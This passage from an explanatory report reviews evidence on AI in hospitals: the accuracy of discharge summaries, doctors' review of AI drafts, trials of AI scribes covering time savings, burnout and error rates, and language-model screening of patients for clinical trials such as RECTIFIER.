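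Doctors' summaries can also contain invented information. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries by doctors and a model for 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. Reviewers who did not know which summaries the model had written rated the two sets about equally overall. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports that the model's summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but that the doctors' were just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors. AI summaries can therefore be good enough to use even with an error rate far above one in 100,000, as long as hospitals know roughly how often the summaries contain errors and of what kind.

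### A summary tool built into the hospital record

Many hospitals now get summaries from the company that supplies their record system. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic's summary tool in a group of seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters. The researchers built an AI detector that split each summary into small factual statements and checked them. In 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

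The 11.79% hallucination rate is an imprecise estimate. The researchers tested the detector against doctors' judgments on only five summaries, which contained 295 statements. It agreed with the doctors on all but nine statements (96.95% agreement). If all nine disagreements were false alarms, the true rate would be nearer 9%, and if all were misses, nearer 15%. The five summaries may also be unrepresentative. Because the rate covers hallucinations of every kind, it cannot be compared with a claim about severe ones.

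A detector with 97% agreement may be good enough to estimate a rate of around 12%, but it could not verify a rate of one in 100,000. At 60 statements per summary, its labels would differ from doctors' on nearly two statements per summary on average. Doctors would have to either sort through many false alarms or accept that the detector misses real errors.

The tool used an average of 5.8% of the patient's available notes. Hospital notes repeat each other and a good summary doesn't need all of them, so Yesil Science is a little harsh in calling this cherry-picking. But selecting notes requires a search, which can miss things. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool at UC San Diego that used only discharge summaries and certain doctors' notes. The notes and the summary together could not exceed 8,192 tokens (the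 pieces of text that a model processes), or roughly 6,000 words.

A test for omissions has to use the whole record, because a reviewer who sees only the selected notes cannot tell that the summary left out an allergy recorded elsewhere.

Regenerating a summary also often changed its meaning. The second version had the same meaning as the first in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, so a doctor who regenerates a summary after checking it has to check the new version too.

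In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. The second figure is worrying given how many statements the detector flagged, though Yesil Science interprets it as a sign of scepticism.

### What doctors catch before signing

Hospitals usually require a doctor to review and sign an AI draft before it enters the record. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial, published as a preprint in October, that measured which errors doctors catch in this review. Researchers at a children's emergency department assigned 153 patients to two groups. For one group, staff assembled the discharge documents from standard templates. For the other, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote drafts, which doctors edited. The analysis covered 117 children,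 58 of them with AI drafts.

The trial's main question was whether families understood the documents better, and they did not. The results for doctors' editing are more revealing:

| Error in the AI draft | Number | Doctors corrected | Left in the final record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition that the record did not support | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

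Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts rather than signing them unread. They were good at removing invented facts but often missed abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. For example, "PE" can mean "physical examination" or "pulmonary embolism", a blood clot in the lung. A doctor who has just examined the child may notice an invented symptom but overlook a wrong expansion, because the expansion is a real medical term in a plausible place.

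The detection rates are uncertain because there were only 22 errors of each kind, but the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (about 60% to 95% for additions and 11% to 50% for abbreviations), so the difference is probably real. The trial took place in one department, where visits are short. A doctor summarising a three-week stay has much more to remember and may miss more errors.

Reviewers judged that none of the 117 final records contained an error with serious consequences. This is reassuring, but by the 3 ÷ *n* rule, the true rate could still be as high as 2.6% across both groups. In the group with AI drafts, which is the relevant one for judging the software, it could be as high as about 5%.

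These results also show that a doctor's review is a useful second check on a good draft but cannot make an unreliable system safe. If doctors catch 82% of a certain kind of error, 18% remain in the signed summaries. To have no more than one such error per 100,000 signed summaries, the drafts would need to have no more than about one per 18,000. If doctors catch only 27%, almost three-quarters of the errors remain.

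Doctors may also edit AI drafts less than they should. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, studied a tool built into Epic's record system at NYU Langone Health in New York. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that across 100 admissions, residents (doctors still in training) changed a smaller share of the AI summaries than of those written by physicians. Senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the summaries that began as AI drafts. A hospital that measured quality by how little doctors edited would have rated the less accurate summaries higher.

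Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the signed records, which shows what doctors missed as well as what they changed. The hospital still has to check both against the patient's notes, but it can do this for a random sample. It also needs to store the original drafts, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an error came from the model or the doctor.

### Time saved after checking

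Careful review takes up some of the time that the software saves. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital that included review time. Eight eye doctors edited AI drafts for six simulated patients, and nine wrote the same documents using templates. Editing a discharge summary took 59 seconds less on average than writing one, but the confidence interval ran from 151 seconds less to 32 seconds more. Referral letters took longer with the AI drafts. The trial was too small to rule out a useful saving, but it does not support claims of a large one.

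Doctors may still benefit in other ways. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that in a ten-week pilot, physicians felt significantly less burnt out, although they saved less time than they thought. The tool linked each statement to the note it came from, which should make invented facts quicker to check, though the links don't help doctors find what the summary left out. According to epocrates, the researchers warned that the benefit could disappear if hospitals responded by giving doctors more patients. Doctors would then also have less time to check the drafts.

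## AI scribes that write notes of medical consultations

Unlike software that summarises existing hospital records, an AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor edits and signs. Suppliers and health services say that scribes save time and reduce burnout. In January 2026 NHS England began promoting them across the English health service, promising to "free up more time for clinicians to focus on their patients". Researchers have tested the effects on doctors in randomised trials, but they know much less about the effects on patients.

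### From speech to transcript to note

A microphone, often in the doctor's phone, picks up the conversation. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into a transcript and tries to identify each speaker. A language model then writes a note from the transcript, usually under standard headings such as history, examination and plan.

The first step, transcription, can go wrong when a patient mumbles or two drugs have similar names. But even a perfect transcript is very different from a medical note, because people change their minds, mention their relatives' illnesses and discuss treatments they decide against. The second step, writing the note, is therefore a text-mining problem in which the software has to pick out the relevant facts and work out whom each one concerns, whether it has happened yet and whether it still applies.

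*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a doctor proposes a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, and then withdraws the idea: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One scribe wrote "Thumb spica applied". It had received a written transcript instead of a recording, so it could not have misheard. A simple check that everything in the note also appears in the transcript would miss the error, because the doctor did say "thumb spica".

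In the same study, a scribe also recorded proposed care as if it had already happened. It listed a heart tracing (ECG) as done when the patient still had to book it, and two antibiotics as prescribed when the doctor had offered a choice between them. It also attributed a grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother, which could change a doctor's estimate of the patient's own risk.

### Minutes saved per note, per visit and per day

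*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). For two months from November 2024, 238 physicians in 14 specialties either used one of two AI scribes or wrote notes as usual. Compared with the control group, time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). It fell by 1.7% with Microsoft's DAX Copilot, but this change was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a 9.4% decrease to a 5.9% increase). The intervals overlap substantially, so it is uncertain which product saves more time.

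Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits. If Nabla's whole 9.5% reduction in note-writing time came from the 29.5% of visits where physicians used it, the notes for those visits took about 32% less time (9.5 ÷ 29.5). A physician who used it for every visit might save less than that, because the physicians may have picked the visits where a scribe helped most.

The second trial took place at UW Health in Wisconsin between August 2024 and March 2025. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants started using a scribe made by Abridge in three waves. The researchers assigned them to waves at random, so they could compare people who had the scribe with people still waiting for it. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower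 Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day. But UW Health's own press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, gives 30 minutes.

The largest study was not randomised. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, published in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026, compared 1,809 clinicians who had access to a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic health systems. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which removes trends that affect both groups equally:

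Effect = change among clinicians with a scribe − change among clinicians without one

Before adjustment, documentation time fell by 0.11 hours in the first group and rose by 0.11 hours in the second, a difference of 0.22 hours, or 13 minutes. After adjustment for the clinician, the month and the number of visits, the estimated reduction was 16 minutes, or 10%. Total time in the electronic record fell by 13.4 minutes, or 3%.

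These savings, including the 16 minutes on documentation, are for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site, reported them as savings "per encounter", which is impossible. Clinicians who later got a scribe had been spending about 161 minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, so saving 16 minutes per visit would eliminate nearly all of that time in ten visits. With half-hour appointments, the saving is about one minute per patient.

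Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, a press release from one of the hospital groups involved, calls the reductions "daily". That is closer to accurate, but many academic doctors see patients for only part of the week. A doctor with 20 scheduled hours would save about 40 minutes a week.

Other studies measure time per visit. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, median note-writing time per appointment fell by 0.5 minutes among scribe users and by 0.2 minutes among other clinicians, a net saving of 18 seconds. The review *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which average note-writing time fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes with a scribe and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes without one, a net saving of 12 seconds.

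Much larger figures tend to come from weaker tests. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, scribes cut documentation time by 69.1%, but the consultations were simulated and did not become significantly shorter. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) had many notes, but their evidence on time came from 177 clinicians' own estimates. The researchers' affiliations include Tandem Health, which sells scribes. Hassey and Gooch (2026), in *The Silent Consultation, Where’s Wally? & Nobody's Story*, report that the evaluation behind NHS England's campaign covered more than 17,000 patient encounters and found savings of two to three minutes per consultation.

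| Study | Time saved | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA trial | 9.5% (Nabla), no significant change (DAX) | Time writing notes, compared with control group |
| Wisconsin trial | 22 minutes | Eight-hour working day |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 16 minutes | Eight hours of scheduled appointments |
| *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* | 0.3 minutes | Appointment |
| NHS England evaluation | 2 to 3 minutes | Consultation |

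The two trials and the JAMA study found fairly similar savings, after accounting for their different units. In the JAMA study, clinicians who used a scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes per eight scheduled hours, although only 32% of those with access used it that much. In the Wisconsin trial, the median clinician used the scribe for 71% of notes, and the saving was 22 minutes. A regular user can probably expect to save about 20 to 30 minutes in a full day of appointments.

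In the JAMA study, documentation time fell by more than total time in the record, and Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spent the difference on other work, such as checking notes and answering patients' messages. Work outside scheduled hours, which doctors particularly resent, did not change significantly. In Wisconsin it seemed to fall, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers excluded the most extreme 3% of observations. The saving in note-writing time persisted when they excluded the top 0.5%.

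### Why burnout may improve more than time does

Early claims about burnout came from surveys of clinicians before and after they started using a scribe. HealthDay's *Ambient documentation technology helps to reduce clinician burnout* (2025) describes one such study of 1,430 clinicians at Mass General Brigham and Emory Healthcare. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) covered six health systems and repeated its survey after 30 days. Neither design can separate the effect of the scribe from that of other changes at work. Clinicians who sign up when they are unusually exhausted may also feel somewhat better a month later even without a scribe.

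The randomised trials dealt with those problems and still found improvements. In Wisconsin, 56.1% of participants had high work exhaustion without the scribe and 35.4% with it. Professional fulfilment, the trial's other main outcome, also rose, but not significantly. At UCLA, scores on a measure of burnout and working conditions with a 40-point range improved by 2.8 points with DAX and 2.7 with Nabla, compared with the control group. The UCLA researchers treated these results as provisional because burnout was a secondary outcome.

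DAX users reported at least as much relief as Nabla users, although DAX did not measurably save time, so time savings cannot explain the whole improvement. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the JAMA study, also said that such modest savings were unlikely to account fully for the changes in burnout found elsewhere. The JAMA study itself did not measure burnout.

Scribes could make doctors' work easier even if they do not save time. A doctor who does not have to type can look at the patient and no longer has to remember every detail until the end of the appointment. After the Wisconsin trial, the researchers interviewed ten participants, who described feeling less mental strain and giving patients more attention. Nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the health system took the scribe away.

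But expectations could produce the same pattern, even with random assignment. Doctors know whether software is writing their notes, and Syfrah's copy of the Wisconsin registry entry lists the masking as "none". Participants had to be willing to use the technology, so many probably hoped it would work, and hope can affect how people answer questions about exhaustion. Having to wait for the scribe may also have led their colleagues to give more negative answers.

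UW Health's chief medical information officer said the trial provided "indisputable data". That is reasonable for the fall in documentation time, which the record system logged automatically, but too strong for the burnout result. Figures for resignations, sick leave and reduced working hours would be more convincing, because clinicians are less likely to change those to please a researcher. Even so, a large improvement in how doctors feel is valuable, and two trials with different products had results in the same direction.

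### Visits and billing

Hospitals also hope that scribes will let doctors see more patients. In the JAMA study, clinicians with a scribe had 0.49 (1.7%) more visits a week than expected. Their unadjusted number of visits still fell, by 1.47 a week, compared with a fall of 1.83 among clinicians without a scribe.

Rotenstein and colleagues estimated that each clinician with a scribe brought in an extra $167 a month at the rates paid by Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The estimate only covers visit fees and does not subtract the price of the software. None of the five health systems required clinicians with a scribe to book more patients.

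A scribe could raise this income by letting doctors see more patients, or by producing fuller notes that justify billing the same patients at a higher level. Rotenstein and colleagues mention both. An extra 0.49 visits a week is about 2.1 a month, so the $167 monthly gain is about $79 per extra visit. That is close to what Medicare pays for a routine follow-up, so the extra visits could explain most of the gain. Higher billing levels might matter more in health systems that push doctors to recover the cost of the scribe.

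Professional coders in Wisconsin checked the diagnosis codes on 6,110 notes and scored them from 0 to 10. Notes written with an AI scribe averaged 6.87 and the others 5.94. This is good evidence that the codes matched the notes better. It doesn't show that the notes were accurate, because a symptom the scribe invented could also support a code.

UW Health seems to have saved more by replacing human scribes. After the trial, it cut the number of clinicians using remote human scribes from 250 to 35, and Afshar and Baumann put the savings at $4.4 million. A hospital that never paid for human scribes could not save money this way.

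### Errors in one note in three

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026. The consultations were 57 recordings of British family doctors with actors as patients, 45 American clinic visits and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. The scribes generated 565 notes.

The researchers then used language models to look for errors. One model checked every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 as important enough to review. Two models from different companies reviewed each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could reasonably defend the note. An error counted only if both models upheld it or, when they disagreed, a third model did.

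By this definition, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). There were 618 verified findings, but the same error could appear more than once, and Fox and colleagues estimate that they represent about 265 distinct errors. These were the largest groups:

| Type of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines | 111 | 33 | Halved the dose of paracetamol |
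| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | Named a patient "Gemzar", a cancer drug |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 22 | Gave the advice for gastroenteritis without the diagnosis |
| Invented date | 44 | 17 | Turned "yesterday" into a calendar date |
| Invented examination | 42 | 10 | Described a physical examination after a phone call |

In one of the most dangerous errors, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and an AI scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who trusted the note might have withheld it.

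Some of the errors would be rarer in a hospital, because patient records would normally supply a name and sex, and the scribes had no access to them. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%. The product that worked from written transcripts made errors in 21.3% of its notes, compared with 40.4% and 42.3% for the two that worked from recordings. The three products are not directly comparable, but the one given transcripts still made errors, so better microphones and speech recognition would not solve the whole problem.

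The headline figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. More lenient instructions can more than triple it. The choice of model also matters: with identical instructions, the stricter of the two reviewing models by itself flagged 27.8% of a sample of the notes, and the other flagged 54.8%. Two doctors agreed with 32 of the 33 verified findings they checked between them, so few of the counted errors were false alarms. But they also thought all 13 rejected candidates they saw were real errors. Either the models rejected many real errors, or doctors tend to agree when someone shows them a possible mistake.

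Omissions are probably undercounted. The models upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. In a quarter of the rejected omissions that the researchers re-examined, the models had accepted the note because the supposedly missing fact appeared under another heading, where a hurried doctor might not look. Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier studies that used human reviewers.

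The study did not compare scribes' notes with notes written by doctors, so it cannot show whether scribes make more mistakes than people. Fox and colleagues cite two studies that did. In one, by a vendor, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. In the other, 30 raters who did not know who had written each note gave lower scores in every category to notes from 11 AI scribes than to notes from 18 people. People did better in both studies, but the second used only five standard cases, and people writing for a study may take more care than a doctor at the end of a long day.

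### What patients and auditors found

Patients have found errors that their doctors missed. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), by the official patient watchdog Healthwatch England, quotes a health professional who noticed a false diagnosis in the summary of their own appointment. The clinic eventually corrected it and called it a typo.

The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) describes further cases that Healthwatch had collected and The Guardian reported at the end of August. One patient was led to believe they had demyelination, nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, because a scribe had dropped the first word of "null demyelination". Another scribe replaced a drug with one that had a similar name, and a third left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. In a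 fourth case, a scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. This last case doesn't fit The Next Web's argument that the people affected were misled by small errors in recording real sentences, not by hallucinations.

Healthwatch received 44 stories through a survey that anyone could choose to answer, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make records more or less accurate. Records already contained errors before scribes were used. Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records* reports an earlier Healthwatch survey that was not specific to scribes.

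Relying on patients to catch errors also requires them to know that a scribe was used. Healthwatch commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026. Of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of their doctors probably did not use one, but some people who sent in stories had learned only afterwards that a scribe was used.

The most detailed official audit comes from Canada. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, had chosen 20 approved suppliers of scribes. The agency had sent every bidder the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals had assessed the resulting notes. The auditors found these problems among the 20 approved systems:

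| Problem | Systems |
|---|---|
| Invented information, such as "no masses found" | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key mental health details in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed such details in both tests | 6 |

All 20 systems made at least one kind of error. Two recordings are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the arrangement took effect in April 2025, so the products have probably improved since. However, the conditions favoured the suppliers, who produced the notes on their own premises and only had to declare that they had not edited them. A supplier could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result.

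Supply Ontario had the assessors' comments and approved the products anyway. Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score, while having a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Accuracy had no minimum mark, so a supplier could score zero for it and still win approval. The auditors recommended giving accuracy more weight, setting a minimum score and requiring doctors to confirm in the software that they have reviewed each note. In an article from JMIR, a publisher of medical research, Ontario doctors responded that scribes are accurate when a physician reviews the note. That may be true of careful reviewers, but doctors miss some errors in AI drafts, and the Ontario tests did not measure how many.

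Better audits need not be expensive. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on language models to check all 565 notes, less than a dollar per note, and published their instructions so that others can repeat the test. A hospital would need permission to send transcripts to the companies that run the models, and doctors would still have to check a sample of the results, especially for omissions.

### What is known about harm to patients

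No study described here shows that scribes have seriously injured patients, but none was designed to detect such injuries. The UCLA trial, in which physicians used a scribe in about 15,250 visits, recorded one adverse event, which was mild. Even if the researchers had detected every serious injury and found none, the true rate could be as high as one in 5,000 visits, by the 3 ÷ *n* rule. They are unlikely to have detected every one, because a physician who overlooks an error in a note will not report it. The trial also lasted only two months, and an allergy entered in error can stay in a record for years before a doctor acts on it.

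Satisfaction surveys have the same weakness. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* reports a survey of 1,003 British family doctors in August 2025. Of the 141 who used scribes, 80% said they spent less time on documentation and 55% rated the notes as better than their usual ones. Yet 45 said errors occurred often or always, and 20 of those reported errors with significant to critical implications. Doctors can evidently like a scribe while knowing it makes serious mistakes, perhaps because they trust themselves to correct them, but their answers cannot account for mistakes they never notice.

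*AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review that found health systems were measuring user satisfaction while neglecting patient safety. Satisfaction may even rise as safety falls, since doctors who check the notes less save more time and may well be happier with the product.

The Wisconsin researchers assessed 7,966 notes, which scored an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. Their published methods include using a language model to score notes. If a model gave these scores, the thoroughness score is weak evidence, because AI checkers are poor at detecting what a note leaves out.

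Some doctors worry that scribes could do indirect harm by weakening clinical reasoning. Gooch, who stopped using a scribe, and Hassey both argue that doctors do part of their clinical thinking while writing the note, so a doctor who only edits a finished draft may miss a possible diagnosis that would have occurred to them while writing. Usher Institute's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients experiences* reports a similar warning from a research review, that scribes could deprive clinicians of chances to learn clinical reasoning. These concerns are plausible, particularly for trainees, but the trials did not test them. Scribes could also improve clinical reasoning, since a doctor who is not typing may listen better and ask more questions.

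A safety trial would have to record consultations in both groups, with patients' consent, and compare the signed notes with the recordings. Reviewers should not know which notes began as AI drafts. The trial would then have to follow patients long enough to see whether errors led to wrong prescriptions, missed tests or delayed diagnoses. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the UCLA researchers want longer studies at several institutions, covering the quality and cost of care as well as doctors' time.

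## Screening patient records for clinical trials

Clinical trials test treatments on volunteers who meet eligibility criteria. Inclusion criteria describe the patients needed, such as people with symptoms of heart failure. Exclusion criteria rule out patients who might be harmed or whose other illnesses would make the results hard to interpret. Research staff find suitable people by reading medical records, and some hospitals now use language models for much of this reading. In the best test so far, a system called RECTIFIER nearly doubled enrolment in a heart-failure trial over a fixed period. Much less is known about the eligible patients such systems reject.

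### Why trials recruit slowly

Hospital databases hold some of the facts needed for screening in fixed fields, such as age, diagnosis codes and the last blood pressure reading. Other facts appear only in doctors' notes. For example, a database may show that a patient takes a chemotherapy drug, but not whether it is for active cancer or for arthritis.

COPILOT-HF, the heart-failure trial that used RECTIFIER, had 6 inclusion and 17 exclusion criteria. A database query could reliably check five of each. Staff had to check the other 13 by reading patients' notes, and the average patient had 120 notes from the past two years.

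Staff who read large volumes of patient records under pressure miss eligible patients. According to *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, 70% of cancer patients who meet a trial's criteria are never offered a place. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that fewer than 10% of adults with cancer enrol in a trial, although most say they would be willing. Hospitals have tried to automate the reading before, including with IBM's Watson. Haddad, Helgeson and colleagues (2021) tested Watson on breast cancer records in *Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence System for Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Screening*.

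Faster screening does not help with other causes of slow enrolment, such as overly strict criteria, inaccurate forecasts and poor coordination between hospitals. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a study of 30 years of trials at MD Anderson that traced slow enrolment to all three.

### How RECTIFIER screens a patient

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, built RECTIFIER on GPT-4 using retrieval-augmented generation. A database query first lists patients with a heart-failure diagnosis and removes those whom the fixed fields already rule out. The researchers rewrote the remaining 13 criteria as yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is on dialysis.

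The software collects the patient's signed notes from the past two years and cuts them into passages of up to 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. It converts each passage and each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the three passages closest to the question. GPT-4 receives those passages and answers yes or no. The software processes each question separately, and staff then check the patients who pass.

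Passage length can affect the system's results. When the researchers tried shorter passages, the system missed that a patient had stopped taking ambrisentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, and identified the patient as still on treatment.

Poor retrieval can cause the model to wrongly include or exclude a patient, depending on the question. If the three passages don't mention a patient's dialysis, the model will probably answer "no" and pass an unsuitable patient on to the staff. If they don't mention the patient's breathlessness, the model may report no symptoms of heart failure and reject someone who qualifies.

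### The accuracy study

Unlu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Enabled Generative Pre-Trained Transformer 4*, refined the questions on two smaller groups of patients and then tested them on 1,894 others. An expert clinician read the charts in a blinded review to provide the correct answers. For 1,509 patients there were enough answers to decide overall eligibility. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

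| | RECTIFIER | Study staff |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients found, out of 1,162 | 1,072 (92.3%) | 1,047 (90.1%) |
| Eligible patients missed | 90 | 115 |
| Ineligible patients rejected, out of 347 | 326 (93.9%) | 290 (83.6%) |
| Ineligible patients accepted | 21 | 57 |

RECTIFIER had slightly better recall than the staff and accepted far fewer unsuitable patients. Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence Accurately Screens Heart Failure Patients for Clinical Trial Eligibility* reports accuracy of 97.9% to 100% for RECTIFIER and 91.7% to 100% for staff. But those ranges are for single questions, and most of the exclusion criteria were rare. Only 3 of 1,414 patients were on dialysis, so a program that always answered "no" to the dialysis question would be 99.8% accurate. Accuracy for overall eligibility was lower, at 92.7% for RECTIFIER and 89.1% for staff.

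RECTIFIER was clearly better than the staff on only one question, whether the patient had symptomatic heart failure, which takes the most judgement. In one case, a doctor had written that an older woman with obesity did not have heart failure because a blood test was normal, and the staff accepted this. RECTIFIER answered that she did. Unlu and colleagues agreed with the software, because a normal result on that test cannot rule out heart failure in people with obesity, but they could not tell how GPT-4 had reached its answer. They also relied on a single expert for the answer key, and another cardiologist might have judged some borderline cases differently.

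Screening cost about 10 cents per patient. Combining the questions into two prompts reduced this to 2 cents, but recall fell to 73.7%. For the 1,509 patients, the two-prompt version would save about $120 but miss roughly 216 more eligible people.

### The randomised comparison

The researchers then tested RECTIFIER during live recruitment for COPILOT-HF and published the results in JAMA in February 2025. TrialX's *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models* reproduces the registered plan, under which a database query would find potentially eligible patients before the researchers assigned them at random to manual or AI-assisted screening. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham tool streamlines heart trial enrollment* gives the size of each group, and Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study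 Finds* gives the outcomes:

| | AI-assisted | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 2,242 | 2,234 |
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Enrolled, as a share of those found eligible | 7.6% | 6.7% |

In the AI-assisted group, staff still briefly reviewed every chart that RECTIFIER had judged eligible, looking for remaining problems. Patient navigators then phoned the patients to invite them to take part, without knowing which method had identified them. More than nine in ten eligible patients in both groups did not enrol, so most of the recruitment losses came after screening.

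HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) reports that AI-assisted screening identified eligible patients at 1.78 times the manual rate (the hazard ratio for eligibility decisions). The hazard ratio for enrolment was 1.79, but this result is much less certain because it is based on only 54 people. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from just above 1 to about 3.

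The trial is good evidence that RECTIFIER is faster, but not that it finds patients staff would never find. Both groups had the same set period for screening. In the accuracy study, staff found nearly as many eligible patients as the software did, so the gap of 174 in the trial probably arose mostly because staff reviewed fewer charts. With more time, they might have found many of the others.

Three of the researchers, including Unlu, hold shares in AIwithCare, a company that Mass General Brigham set up to offer RECTIFIER to other hospitals. The hospital group already has more than 20 uses of RECTIFIER running or in preparation.

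### Results at other hospitals

In a second randomised study, published in Nature Communications in 2026, Parikh, Kolla and Beothy found that help from a language model improved accuracy but saved no time. Trained staff reviewed past records of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer, with or without the model. Accuracy was 76.5% with the model and 71.1% without it. Reviewing a chart took 37.4 minutes with the model and 37.8 minutes without it.

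In *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*, Parikh reports that staff accuracy rose from 81% to 91% with AI on tumour biomarkers, but fell on performance status, a score for how well a patient copes with daily life. Staff tended to follow the model when it was badly wrong, and they sometimes did worse than it would have done alone because they distrusted it when it was right. Overall, though, the model alone was less accurate than the staff.

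Parikh thinks the staff used the time they saved on searching to check the model's work. This probably explains the difference from the heart-failure trial, where staff did not have to read the charts that RECTIFIER rejected and only skimmed the ones it accepted. *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening* (Rosenthal, 2025) shows a similar contrast at Memorial Sloan Kettering, where a system sends only unclear cases to staff. With the model's explanations already filled in, the time to review one of those cases fell from 20 minutes to 43 seconds, which is enough to judge an explanation but not to look for a note that the model overlooked.

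Winship Cancer Institute, where Parikh works, quotes his estimate that better accuracy could mean 10 to 20 additional patients a week at a busy cancer centre. With an accuracy gain of 5.4 percentage points, staff would have to review about 185 charts, taking 115 hours, to find even ten more. This also assumes that every corrected chart belongs to an eligible patient, but some corrections would instead remove people who don't qualify. The study did not measure enrolment. Mendel.ai, an AI company, funded it but had no role in the design or analysis.

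Cleveland Clinic used Synapsis AI during recruitment for a heart study. According to Clinical Research News' *AI Tool Adding Speed and Diversity to Cleveland Clinic Trials* (2026), the system reviewed 1,476 patients and suggested 46 possible matches, and seven people enrolled. Usual recruitment had missed 29 of 30 matches. On a random sample of 100 patients, the system answered 96.2% of 7,700 questions correctly. With 77 questions per patient, that is an average of about three wrong answers each, and one wrong answer can exclude someone.

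Larger deployments have so far produced mainly operational figures. Caffrey (2026), in *Ochsner Health, Paradigm Health Partnership Expands Clinical Trial Access Across the Gulf South*, reports that a system covering 47 hospitals increased screening capacity by 41% and cut manual review by 75%. Neither figure measures how many more patients joined a trial. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* notes that TrialGPT, a research system, cut screening time by 42.6% in a user study but has not been shown to do so in routine work.

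### Patients whom the software wrongly excludes

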